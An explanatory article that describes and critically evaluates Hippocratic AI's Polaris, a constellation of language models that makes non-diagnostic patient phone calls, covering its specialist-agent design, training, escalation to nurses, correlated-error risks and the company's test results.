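# Polaris: Hippocratic AI's 2024 paper on a safety-focused group of language models for patient phone calls

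## What is Polaris, and what happens during a call?

Polaris is a system of large language models that telephones patients and talks with them about their medicines, test results, diet and appointments. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on text and produces replies by predicting the next word. The Californian company Hippocratic AI built the system, and Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues described it in *Polaris*, a paper they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 20 March 2024. All of them worked for the company, so the paper is a developer's account of its own product.

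Only one model, the primary agent, speaks to the patient. Specialist agents read the conversation as it unfolds and advise the primary agent. Each specialist is made of one or more models and has a single job, such as checking doses. The paper calls this arrangement a constellation. When a call looks risky, the system escalates it by passing the call, or a note about it, to a human clinician. Hippocratic AI now calls the 2024 system Polaris 1.0 to distinguish it from the larger versions that followed.

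### The company and its case

Munjal Shah launched Hippocratic AI in 2023. According to *Hippocratic AI*, a profile by the investor research arm Contrary Research, the idea came out of a conversation between Shah and Hemant Taneja of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, as ChatGPT was spreading fast among patients and clinicians. Shah refuses to call an AI agent a nurse, according to the summary of the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast interview *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, but the 2024 paper uses nurses as its standard of comparison.

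The paper opens with a shortage of healthcare staff. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a federal finding that 16.7% of American hospitals expected a critical staff shortage in 2023, and a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that more than 200,000 nursing posts will need filling every year until 2031. In a 2023 survey, 28.7% of nurses were considering leaving their jobs. The paper also includes a forecast, taken from a web page of the software company Oracle, of a gap of more than four million health workers by 2026. Demand for care rises with age, and Mukherjee and colleagues expect the number of Americans over 65 to grow from 46 million to 90 million by 2050.

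In *Polaris*, the blog post that announced the work, Mukherjee and Gamble (2024) argue that software that summarises records or sorts an inbox saves clinicians time, but that even a 50% gain in efficiency would not end the staffing shortage. They conclude that hospitals would need software that carries out whole tasks without a person on the line. This is an argument about demand, and whether a machine should meet that demand depends on how safely it makes the calls, which staffing figures don't measure.

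### What "non-diagnostic" covers

The paper limits Polaris to what it describes as low-risk, non-diagnostic conversations, which neither diagnose an illness nor inform a clinical decision. Polaris might ask whether a patient is taking a prescription, confirm an appointment, go over the instructions before a procedure, review a diet or pass on a test result. The paper contrasts this with AMIE, a conversational system that other researchers built to help physicians reach diagnoses.

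The line between patient education and diagnosis can be thin. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, a patient asks about a thyroid reading of 5.5. The agent replies that the value is slightly high, that this might mean the thyroid is making too little hormone, and that the patient should talk to the doctor. A nurse could fairly call that patient education, but it is also a step towards naming a condition.

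The paper uses three kinds of outgoing call as examples throughout: a follow-up after a hospital stay for congestive heart failure, a regular check-in for chronic kidney disease, and a preparatory call before a colonoscopy. In the heart-failure script, Polaris confirms who is on the line, goes through every current medicine and its dose, and asks about breathlessness, chest pain, a dry cough and swelling. It also asks whether the patient has gained more than two pounds in a day or five in a week, and whether they now need extra pillows at night.

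Patients seldom answer in clinical terms. The paper gives the example of a patient who says "my shoes do not fit", from which the system should infer swollen ankles, then fluid retention, then worsening heart failure. A call often lasts more than 20 minutes, with several dozen turns on each side.

### One turn, step by step

A call begins with an identity check. The program keeps the patient's electronic health record, which contains diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, out of the primary agent's prompt until the patient has confirmed their full name and either their date of birth or record number. After that, the program handles every turn in much the same way.

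When the patient stops speaking, the system treats the silence as the end of the turn, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. If the patient starts talking again, the system restarts its work with the fuller text.

The specialists read the conversation in parallel, each with its own prompt. They output labelled fields with values, such as the name of a medicine and whether the dose is correct, high or low. Ordinary rule-based code reads those fields and updates a record of where the call stands. It also adds tasks to the primary agent's prompt and deletes outdated ones. Tasks are short instructions or facts that the patient never sees. The primary agent uses this prompt to produce its reply, which a speech synthesiser speaks.

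Only text passes between these parts, so the system makes no use of pitch, intonation or signs of emotion in the patient's voice, a limitation Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge.

They also set the process out in notation. The agents are A₁ to Aₙ, with A₁ as the primary agent. The history Hₜ is the list of exchanges before turn t, each a pair (uᵢ, rᵢ) of the patient's utterance and the agent's response. Sₜ is the state of the system at turn t, which includes the items on the call's checklist that are still open. Writing Oᵢ for the output of specialist Aᵢ, the state changes by the rule

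Sₜ₊₁ = Update(Sₜ, O₂, O₃, …, Oₙ)

and Tₜ₊₁ is the set of tasks that the same outputs generate.

Algorithm 1 in the paper sets out this procedure. The program starts with a working copy of the state and an empty set of tasks. It builds a prompt for every specialist from the history and the state, and sends all the prompts before waiting for any answer. It then collects the outputs one at a time, applies each to the working copy, and adds any tasks to the set. After the last output, the working copy becomes the new state. The program builds the primary agent's prompt from the history, the new state and the tasks, gets the reply, and appends the patient's words and the reply to the history. Because the specialists run at the same time, the wait is roughly as long as the slowest one takes.

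The algorithm's indices are inconsistent. Hₜ stops before turn t, but the algorithm appends exchange t + 1, so as written, no model receives the patient's newest words before the reply. The sample dialogues make clear that the models do receive them, so this is only an error in notation. A more important gap in practice is that the algorithm doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between tasks. T is the union of the tasks that the specialists' outputs call for, and the primary agent has to resolve any conflicts among them.

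### A reading of 140 over 90

The paper illustrates a call with a simulated patient, a person playing a patient from a written case. The agent asks when the patient last checked their blood pressure, and the patient gives the reading instead, 140 over 90. When the agent asks whether there is anything else to mention, the patient says no, then adds that the reading is probably up because of a bowl of miso soup at a restaurant the night before.

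Two specialists now issue tasks. The specialist for laboratory values and vital signs gives the normal ranges, 90 to 120 for the upper number and 60 to 80 for the lower, and marks both of the patient's numbers as high. The human intervention specialist, which handles escalation, instructs the primary agent to tell the patient that it has noted the high blood pressure and will let the care team know.

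The primary agent replies that salty foods such as some miso soup can cause a temporary rise, that it has made a note for the care team, and that it would like to move on to the patient's test results. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a conflict that the primary agent resolves by prioritizing the human intervention specialist. The reply includes the promise to inform the care team but omits the normal ranges. Algorithm 1 does not enforce this priority, which comes from training on examples that physicians and nurses labelled to show how to merge several tasks into one answer.

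The example is a mild test of conflict, since a single reply could easily have carried out both tasks. It also shows how much freedom the primary agent keeps, because neither task mentions soup or salt. The patient offered the reassuring explanation, and the primary agent endorsed it on its own. Escalation here meant leaving a note to be read later, but in more serious cases the system transfers the call to a nurse.

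### Why delay shapes the design

Every additional check takes time, and on the phone a long pause sounds like a fault. But a reply that comes too early cuts the patient off, and NVIDIA, whose chips run Hippocratic AI's models, describes replying without interrupting as critical for building trust in clinical settings.

Specialists can work synchronously or asynchronously. The primary agent has to wait for a synchronous specialist before replying, such as when a patient asks about a hospital's visiting rules and the answer must be looked up. To reduce the average delay, a detector model first checks whether the question needs a lookup, and most turns skip it. An asynchronous specialist works in the background while the conversation continues, and its result enters the prompt at a later turn. The patient doesn't have to wait, but the advice may arrive after the subject has changed, which is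 one reason the program clears out stale tasks.

The paper describes both modes, but in the section on future work Mukherjee and colleagues state that they "focused on the synchronous mode". The slower background jobs, such as finding an affordable medication plan or checking many prescriptions against a patient's genetic profile, were still plans in 2024. Given the focus on synchronous work, the blood pressure dialogue is slightly puzzling, because the tasks appear one turn after the reading. Mukherjee and colleagues do not comment on the delay. Either a specialist responding late or a follow-up question from the escalation protocol would explain it.

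To avoid delays, Hippocratic AI also let the primary agent decide when to move to the next topic on the checklist. It found that the primary agent and the checklist specialist could disagree about whether a topic was finished, which would leave the call stuck. Having both models reason at length and then reconcile their views would have taken too long for a voice call, so the checklist specialist only records the primary agent's decision. This makes the conversation flow better but removes a second opinion on whether the agent covered the topic properly.

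### Size and training

The same time limit kept the individual models medium-sized. The primary agent has between 70 and 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the specialists' language models have between 50 and 100 billion each. The figure of over one trillion parameters is the total for the whole constellation. The paper lists 14 component models, including a search model that finds relevant passages of hospital policy. The authors note that they describe only some of their specialists.

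The company first trained a foundation model on proprietary text, including care plans, regulatory documents, medical manuals and drug databases. The Polaris paper doesn't give the amount of text or name any model the company started from. The primary agent then went through three stages of training.

General instruction tuning came first and taught the model to follow complex instructions, including ones that call for arithmetic or several steps of logic.

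The next stage, conversation and agent tuning, relied mainly on simulated calls. Registered nurses talked with actors who played patients from fictional case files. The actors were told to be difficult by mispronouncing drug names, giving a blood sugar reading when the nurse wanted blood pressure, or asking where to park. The nurses marked where in the transcript a specialist should act and what it should do. After the company trained models on these calls, the models took over the nurse's role, and nurses reviewed their replies and rewrote poor ones. The primary agent and the specialists were trained together so that each learned to work with the other's output. A call of several dozen turns became several dozen training examples, because the state and tasks in the prompt change at every turn.

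In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, nurses ranked several candidate replies to the same prompt. They prioritized medical safety and accuracy, then considered empathy, bedside manner and how well the reply educated the patient. If no candidate was acceptable, the nurse wrote a better one, which still had to carry out the specialists' tasks. The nurses' preferences shaped the replies that other nurses later graded in the company's tests.

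Hippocratic AI did not release the model weights or the training data, so an outside team could rebuild the general layout from Algorithm 1 but could not rerun the system the paper describes.

### Later versions

Polaris is much larger today. Mukherjee, in *Polaris 2.0*, reported more than three trillion parameters, over twenty support models and a primary model six times the size of the original. In March 2025 the company launched Polaris 3.0, with 4.2 trillion parameters across 22 models, according to Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* lists 4.1 trillion parameters for Polaris 4.0 and over five trillion for Polaris 5.0, whose primary model has 700 billion. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 6 Ultra on 2 November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*, reported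 that it has 7.4 trillion parameters, with a primary model of 671 billion, 30 specialist models and 142 monitors that run continuously in live use. It plans its next sentence while the patient is still hearing the current one. The delay before its first sentence is 278 milliseconds.

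## Why would several models be safer than one?

Mukherjee and colleagues rely on three safeguards to make Polaris safe. Hippocratic AI trains the primary agent on medical evidence, specialist agents give it facts and check what it says, and a human clinician takes over when a call becomes risky.

Most of the argument is about the specialists, which are meant to add focus and redundancy. The primary agent needs a long prompt to hold a natural conversation, but most of that prompt is irrelevant to a question such as whether a dose is too high. Mukherjee and colleagues expect a model with a short, targeted instruction to reason better. Redundancy means that if the primary agent misses something, a specialist should still catch it. Unlike redundancy, focus can help even if all the models have the same weaknesses.

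### The errors each specialist targets

The medication specialist contains two models. One lists every medicine that comes up in the conversation, even when its name is mangled. The other checks the dose the patient reports against the health record and labels it correct, high or low. In a sample dialogue, a patient isn't always sure whether they have taken their digoxin, so they might take another dose to be safe. The specialist supplies the prescribed dose, 125 micrograms once a day, and the primary agent explains it to the patient.

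Over-the-counter medicines, which patients buy without a prescription, may not appear in the health record, so the specialist checks them against physician-approved tables showing which ones are unsuitable for each condition. A patient with stage 3b chronic kidney disease, for example, should avoid ibuprofen, even for a headache.

The specialist also checks the total dose. In one example, a patient reports taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day, a total of 4,800 mg. The specialist's task treats a total above 3,200 mg as potentially harmful and calls for escalation, and the primary agent offers to connect the patient to a nurse. A single model would have to notice the drug, calculate the total, recall the limit and interrupt a friendly conversation, all in one reply.

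Patients often mispronounce drug names, and speech recognition garbles them further. The specialist has the primary agent ask questions until the name is clear. If the medicine is in neither the health record nor the tables, the primary agent gives no general advice and refers the patient to a clinician.

The specialist for laboratory values and vital signs checks each number against both a normal range and a plausible one. The normal range can shift with age, sex, medicines and recent meals. For the upper blood pressure number, the plausible range is 60 to 250. A reading of 125 is slightly high but believable, while a reading of 500 leads the agent to ask whether the patient made a mistake. A reading of 190 is plausible but alarming, so it goes to the specialist that handles escalation. The specialist for laboratory values and vital signs also looks for trends, so the agent tells a patient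 whose long-term blood sugar measure is 5.6% that it has come down from 7.2%.

The nutrition specialist helps patients choose from the menus of chain restaurants. It calculates limits for one meal from the patient's weight and conditions, then filters the dishes. Mukherjee and colleagues present one sample answer as a good one, but it contains an error. The agent advises a patient with kidney disease to keep a meal to 450 calories and 135 grams of fat, but that much fat contains about 1,215 calories. The figure was probably a limit on calories from fat, mislabeled as grams, since 135 is 30% of 450.

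Questions about visiting hours or payment plans go to the hospital and insurer policy specialist. It rewrites the patient's question, finds the three most similar passages in the hospital's documents and passes them to the primary agent. This helps keep the primary agent from inventing rules, and a hospital can change a policy without anyone retraining a model.

The privacy specialist doesn't rely on the primary agent to protect the patient's health record. The primary agent forwards the name and date of birth it hears to a separate component, which compares them with a protected database. If they don't match, the component reports the failure without revealing the correct details, and the call ends after a few failed attempts. The health record stays out of the prompt until the details match, so even someone who tries to trick the primary agent can't extract it before then.

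The checklist specialist helps keep the primary agent from missing topics. It removes finished topics from the agent's prompt and leaves the unfinished ones there, so that a chat about gardening doesn't displace a question about chest pain.

### Reaching a human nurse

The human intervention specialist handles escalation in three stages, each with its own model. A symptom detector reads every turn. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, a patient who calls a problem at work "a pain in the neck" needs no help, but one whose neck really hurts at work might.

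When the detector finds a symptom, the system adds a fixed set of follow-up questions to the primary agent's prompt, and a state model tracks whether the patient has answered them. Once the system has enough information, an evaluator model decides whether to transfer the call. To train the three models, nurses played patients and then labelled the turn where the symptom came up, the turn where the information was complete, and whether a human should step in.

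The follow-up questions can prevent needless transfers, but the stages run in sequence, so they don't back each other up. If the detector misses the symptom, the other two models never assess it. If each stage passed on 95% of the true emergencies that reached it, only about 86% would reach a nurse (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). The medication and laboratory specialists provide other routes, as in the ibuprofen case, but each of these also needs a model to flag the problem. A nurse can't correct a mistake on a call that the system never passes on, although the care team can read the transcript afterwards.

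### When checkers share a blind spot

The chance that an error gets past both the primary agent and a specialist is

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(specialist fails, given that the primary has failed)

A specialist model that fails in 5% of all cases might fail in a much larger share of the cases the primary agent gets wrong, because those tend to be harder.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a proposal for auditing clinical AI, gives an example in which a clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than independence would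 predict.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Polaris's agents may therefore share errors, because one company trained them all, largely on calls simulated by the same kinds of nurses and actors.

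Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in medicine when they tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). Voting groups of three did no better than their best member, and all three members chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions.

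Polaris doesn't take votes, though. Its specialists have different jobs and consult records and tables, and another result from Wind and colleagues suggests that good information can help where voting doesn't. When they gave the models a short explanation by a clinician, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is a best case, because the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote the explanations. The rate was 9.6% when the models were given passages that software retrieved from a radiology website. A prescribed dose in a health record is more like the clinician's explanation, since it answers the question directly, while a search through hospital policies is more like the retrieved passages. But a single model could also benefit from seeing the right record at the right moment, so this result supports using reference tables more than using several models.

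A human offers a more independent check than another model does. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 case descriptions in which the errors of physicians and models were more diverse than those of different models. But people can lose that independence when they defer to a machine. In a randomised trial they also cite, physicians who received wrong advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI. A nurse who takes over a call and trusts the agent's account of it could repeat the agent's mistake.

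All the models in Polaris also depend on the same transcript. If speech recognition turns a blood pressure of 190 into 119, the specialist sees a normal value and has no reason to raise an alarm. In the company's later account of the system, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many apparent reasoning errors are really input errors. Short answers are especially risky because software can confuse "no" with "now" or "five" with "fine". Polaris 4 compares one-word answers with the context of the call, which cut errors on them from 2.4% to 0.2%. It also asks the patient to clarify when it detects uncertainty.

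Another gap in the 2024 design is that no model reviews the primary agent's reply before the patient hears it. Algorithm 1 runs the specialists before the primary agent composes the reply, so if the primary agent states the wrong dose despite being given a correct task, a specialist can only catch the error on a later turn. Polaris 4 checks some replies in draft. For policy questions, one model filters out irrelevant passages and another checks that the remaining ones support the answer.

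### The cost of coordination

Using several models has three drawbacks, according to the 2024 paper. A detector that wrongly finds a medicine or a symptom adds noise to the primary agent's prompt. Specialists can issue conflicting tasks. The primary agent also becomes harder to train, because it has to learn which tasks to follow and how to combine them. Mukherjee and colleagues call this the hardest part of its training.

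When Wind and colleagues added one distracting sentence to the clinician's explanation, high-risk errors rose from 2.6% to 3.5%. False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is, because a model that leans towards reporting errors will catch many real ones only by flagging correct notes too. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compares models' verdicts on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one containing an error. Models often gave both notes the same verdict, even when they had located the relevant text. The two sentences about neck pain are a good kind of test because a detector has to get both right.

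Hand-offs between models can fail too. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,400 hospital patients with abdominal pain. It compared 8 systems in which one model did everything with 26 in which separate models ordered tests, interpreted results and made a diagnosis. In pairwise comparisons, the multi-agent systems won 87.5% of the time at interpreting laboratory values, but only 52.9% at diagnosis.

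One of the multi-agent systems combined the models that performed best at each job. It diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best multi-agent system and 75.6% for the best single model. The model that ordered tests sometimes stopped too early, so the model that made the diagnosis lacked the results it needed and invented results in 13.9% of cases. The best multi-agent system did this in 0.4% of cases.

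Models from different companies are less likely to share blind spots. But in tests by Bedi and colleagues, systems that combined three different models tended to diagnose less accurately, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unlike Bedi and colleagues, Hippocratic AI trains its agents together, which should prevent many failed hand-offs but could also make the agents' errors more alike.

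Replacing a specialist with a better one could make the whole system worse if the primary agent has learned to work with the old one. Engineers would therefore need to test complete calls again after each replacement. This complicates another advantage that the 2024 paper claims for the design, that one specialist can be updated or replaced without disrupting the rest.

### With and without the specialists

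The direct way to test the redundancy argument is an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. The 2024 paper has no ablation and instead compares Polaris with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which differ from Polaris in training as well as design. The 2026 paper reports error rates for Polaris 4's main model alone and for its full constellation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

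| Type of error | Main model alone | Full constellation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Labs and vitals | 1.5% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Escalation | 7.4% | 0.07% | 99.1% |
| Medical speech recognition | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0% |

If the reported figures are accurate, the rest of the system misses only about one in 310 of the main model's medication errors. To achieve that, the specialist models would have to share almost none of the main model's blind spots, a much better result than research on correlated errors would suggest. Access to health records and drug tables could explain part of the difference.

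However, the 2026 paper doesn't show that both columns come from the same calls. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the clinical error rates to retrospective audits of live calls, but they don't give the number of calls or explain how they tested the main model alone. Unless the company let patients talk to a version without the specialist models, it must have replayed recorded calls or used simulated ones.

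At such low rates, an auditor must review many calls to find examples of harm. Amoei and colleagues point out that if a serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, an auditor needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 0.01% requires about 100,000.

The main model may also be a poor stand-in for the best possible single model. If it learned to rely on tasks from the specialists, as the 2024 primary agent did, it could do worse without them than a model trained to work alone.

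Speech recognition errors raise a further doubt. In live calls, the software still gets 0.5% of medicine names and numbers wrong, fifty times the constellation's medication error rate, although the two rates may have different denominators. Clarifying questions may correct most of these errors. But the 2026 paper describes the company's retrospective reviews as covering transcripts, logs and incident reports, and doesn't mention recordings. A reviewer who reads only the transcript could mistake a misheard dose for a correct one.

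The paper gives a clearer before-and-after comparison for appointments. Across thousands of audited interactions, the agent told patients about bookings that didn't exist in 0.49% of cases, compared with 0.13% when a checker consulted the scheduling system during the call. The checker removed about 73% of the false bookings but missed the rest, even though it could look up the right answer. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, other models caught the remaining false bookings within minutes, so staff could call the patients back.

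### Why did escalations fall?

Polaris escalated 3.4% of connected calls to a human in June 2025 and 0.77% in August. Hippocratic AI attributes the first figure to Polaris 3 and the second to Polaris 4. Both figures include immediate transfers, which fell from 1.22% to 0.26%, and calls that need a clinician's review within 24 hours.

This saves clinicians a lot of work, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to better follow-up questions from the specialist models. But a lower escalation rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. To find out, clinicians would have to review a random sample of the calls that the system did not escalate and count the patients who needed help. The mix of calls may also have changed. Patients mention symptoms in only 2.74% of scheduling calls, so a larger share of scheduling calls could lower the escalation rate without any change in the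 models.

The escalation specialist's reported error rate also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, and the company classed all the remaining errors as harmless. But this improvement doesn't account for the drop in escalations. If needless escalations counted as errors, and both rates are shares of connected calls, eliminating every needless escalation would have lowered the escalation rate by at most 0.32 percentage points, but it fell by 2.63. Either the company didn't count needless escalations as errors, or most of the drop had another cause, such as a different mix of calls or a higher threshold for involving a nurse.

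## What did the company's tests find?

The 2024 paper reports two kinds of test. In the first, clinicians played patients on the phone and then rated the call. In the second, nurses and researchers marked how Polaris and two general-purpose models answered set problems, such as a patient taking too much of an allergy medicine. Hippocratic AI designed and ran both, as well as RWE-LLM, the larger programme that followed.

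### Clinicians playing patients

Hippocratic AI recruited more than 1,100 American registered nurses and more than 130 physicians and checked their licences. It gave them written cases and asked them to play the patient accurately while adding complications from their own experience. They knew that the caller would be an AI agent still in development. After the calls, they filled in a survey and could flag any call that contained an error. The company's clinical team reviewed every flagged call.

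For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues chose 60 of the nurses at random to also take calls from human nurses. These callers were a separate team who knew the aims of the calls and had the same patient information as Polaris. Physicians did not rate the human nurses.

The results cover just over 3,475 conversations. The company left out evaluations from participants whose first conversations were shorter than twenty turns, or about four minutes. This removes people who did not take the task seriously, but it could also remove people who hung up because the agent was confusing or slow. The paper doesn't report how many people the company left out.

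| Survey result | Human nurses (nurses' ratings) | Polaris (nurses' ratings) | Polaris (physicians' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside manner, average | 82.67% | 86.32% | 84.91% |
| Conversation quality, average | 85.24% | 84.43% | 82.56% |
| As effective as a nurse | 87.34% | 85.66% | 86.70% |
| Patient education, average | 78.48% | 88.24% | 90.79% |
| Advice: nothing incorrect | 81.16% | 96.94% | 96.20% |
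| Advice: incorrect but harmless | 14.72% | 1.74% | 2.19% |
| Advice: possible minor harm | 4.12% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| Advice: possible severe harm | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| Advice: possible death | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that Polaris performs about as well as human nurses overall. Its lead on bedside manner comes from one of four questions, whether the caller got to know the patient as a person. Polaris scored 78.43% on that question and the nurses 57.58%. The nurses scored higher on the other three, which ask whether the patient felt listened to, cared about and comfortable confiding. They averaged about 91.0% on those, and Polaris about 88.9%.

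Polaris has a broader lead in patient education, where it scored higher than the human nurses on all five questions. The gap was widest on general topics such as diet and exercise (83.45% to 69.68%) and narrowest on covering every critical item (89.86% to 86.04%). An agent that never has to hurry has an advantage here, but the paper doesn't compare call lengths. Polaris scored 85.66% on being as effective as a nurse, which is a better result than it seems because the human nurses scored only 87.34%.

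Participants knew when they were talking to a machine, so their expectations may have affected all these scores. Someone who expects little of a machine may be impressed when it remembers their dog, while a nurse may hold a colleague to a stricter standard. Distrust of machines would instead lower the machine's scores.

### How much does zero severe harm prove?

The participants found something incorrect in the human nurses' advice 18.84% of the time, compared with 3.06% for Polaris in the nurses' ratings. Errors that the participants considered harmless account for about 13 percentage points of that 16-point gap. The rates for advice that could do at least minor harm were 4.12% for the human nurses and 1.32% for Polaris.

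Only Polaris gave advice that participants thought could do severe harm. The two percentages probably represent one call each, because one in 685 is 0.15%, one in about 2,800 is 0.04%, and those totals add up to roughly the number of conversations in the study.

The human nurses' score of zero is weak evidence. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

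p ≈ 3/n

as the upper 95% bound on the true rate. The paper doesn't say how many calls the human nurses made. If each of the 60 participants took three, n would be 180 and the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, about eleven times the physicians' figure for Polaris. Showing that the nurses' rate was below 0.15% would have taken about 2,000 calls without a severe error. Polaris's rate is uncertain too, since one severe error in 685 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

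The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these results. It also compares 60 nurses' ratings of human callers with a much larger group's ratings of Polaris. Those 60 nurses rated both, so comparing only their ratings would have removed the effect of some raters being stricter than others. The paper also omits the number of human callers. If there were only a few, one caller's repeated mistake could account for many of the errors.

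### The specialist tests

Hippocratic AI tested individual skills by giving the same problems to Polaris, GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, from June 2023) and LLaMA-2 70B Chat, which is in the same size class as Polaris's individual agents. All three used the same speech recognition, synthetic voice and telephone system, but GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 ran without specialist agents.

In most of the tests, the company took a snippet of conversation between a nurse and an actor playing a patient, added a final line from the patient, and had reviewers mark the model's single reply. The tests on garbled drug names and restaurant menus used longer phone conversations.

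| Test | LLaMA-2 70B | GPT-4 | Polaris | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab value against normal range | 48% | 78% | 96% | 94% |
| Trends in lab values | 1% | 86% | 92% | – |
| Effects of medicines on lab values | 0% | 74% | 80% | 63% |
| Prescription adherence | 72% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| OTC medicines unsuitable for a condition | 31% | 56% | 89% | 46% |
| OTC overdose | 9% | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Garbled drug names | 68% | 91% | 96% | – |
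| Restaurant menus | 2% | 28% | 74% | – |
| Identity verification | 40% | 96% | 100% | – |
| Hospital and insurer policy | 18% | 36% | 86% | – |

The overdose test produced one of the widest gaps between Polaris and GPT-4. In a sample case, a patient reports taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine with a recommended daily maximum of 75 mg. Polaris offers to connect the patient to a nurse. GPT-4 replies that the medicine is generally safe, suggests mentioning it to the doctor and moves on to blood sugar.

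GPT-4 did slightly better than Polaris at checking whether patients took their prescriptions correctly. In the sample case, GPT-4's reply quotes the prescribed dose, so the model had the information it needed. In the restaurant test, by contrast, Polaris could consult a menu database that the company's nutritionists had extended by hand.

The policy test is better evidence that the specialist models help. Mukherjee and colleagues included all the information needed in the prompts for GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, but GPT-4 answered only 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for Polaris. This fits the argument that a model does better when it is given only the relevant passages.

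These scores also depend on how the replies were marked. When a patient with high blood pressure mentions taking Advil, Polaris advises against it, while GPT-4 asks about the dose and frequency to check that it is safe. The paper presents GPT-4's reply as a failure, but the test allowed only one reply, so GPT-4 couldn't use the patient's answer. In another case, GPT-4 calls the allergy medicine Zyrtec-D generally safe but suggests monitoring blood pressure. The reviewers marked this as correct, even though the paper says the medicine isn't generally recommended for that patient.

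Polaris also scored higher than the nurses on all five tests the nurses took. Polaris had its reference tables, but the paper doesn't say whether the nurses could look anything up, as they could at work.

The table doesn't give the number of test cases for any row. A difference between 82% and 38% would be convincing even with 50 cases per model, but a difference between 94% and 97% could easily be chance with 100. The table also has no row for escalation, the safeguard the safety case depends on most, although the overdose test covers part of it. The paper describes a test on fluid and protein limits for patients with heart or kidney disease but gives no score for it.

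### Comparisons with newer models

The comparison with GPT-4 is now of historical interest. Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o as the baseline in their 2026 paper because many voice agents ran on it. They report that it made errors in 18.0% of cases involving labs and vital signs, 10.9% of those involving medicines and 15.0% of escalation decisions. Polaris 4's main model had lower error rates on all three even without its specialist models, but the paper doesn't explain how the company tested either model alone on live calls.

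Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* describes a comparison with more recent models. Three are small, fast text models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku), which the company connected to outside speech software. Three others, from Amazon, OpenAI and Google, take in and produce speech directly. Hippocratic AI says that, across more than 50 benchmarks, Polaris 5.0 outperforms the leading models that are fast enough for voice calls.

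Hippocratic AI did not score the stronger models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the voice tests, because they take more than three seconds to start speaking. Excluding slow models makes sense when choosing one to talk to patients, but it means the tests don't show whether a stronger general model would match the constellation's medical judgement, for example when checking calls in the background.

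That question matters for the company's case against general models. *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough* (Parikh, 2026) argues that even the most capable models fall well below the accuracy that clinical calls need. Parikh calculates that a model that is right 98% of the time on each of ten steps gets all ten right less than 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817), assuming that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. The calculation shows why small error rates matter on a long call, but it doesn't measure the error rates of the strongest models.

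The escalation test is the largest, with 3,400 call transcripts in eight categories of symptoms. Three nurses labelled each transcript, and a senior clinician settled cases where they didn't agree closely enough. Polaris 5.0 was right 99.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 99.54% to 99.87%), which means it made about eight or nine mistakes. It would help to know how many were missed emergencies and how many needless transfers. This test fills the gap left in 2024, at least for written transcripts.

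The other tests are smaller, with about 300 cases for each drug benchmark and an average of about 160 for each task. The drug-name test uses pairs that often cause trouble in live calls, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Parikh says the company trains its models on failures that clinicians label in live and simulated calls. If any of the test cases also appeared in that training, Polaris would have an advantage over models from other companies. The benchmark's methodology notes don't mention keeping the test cases separate from the training data.

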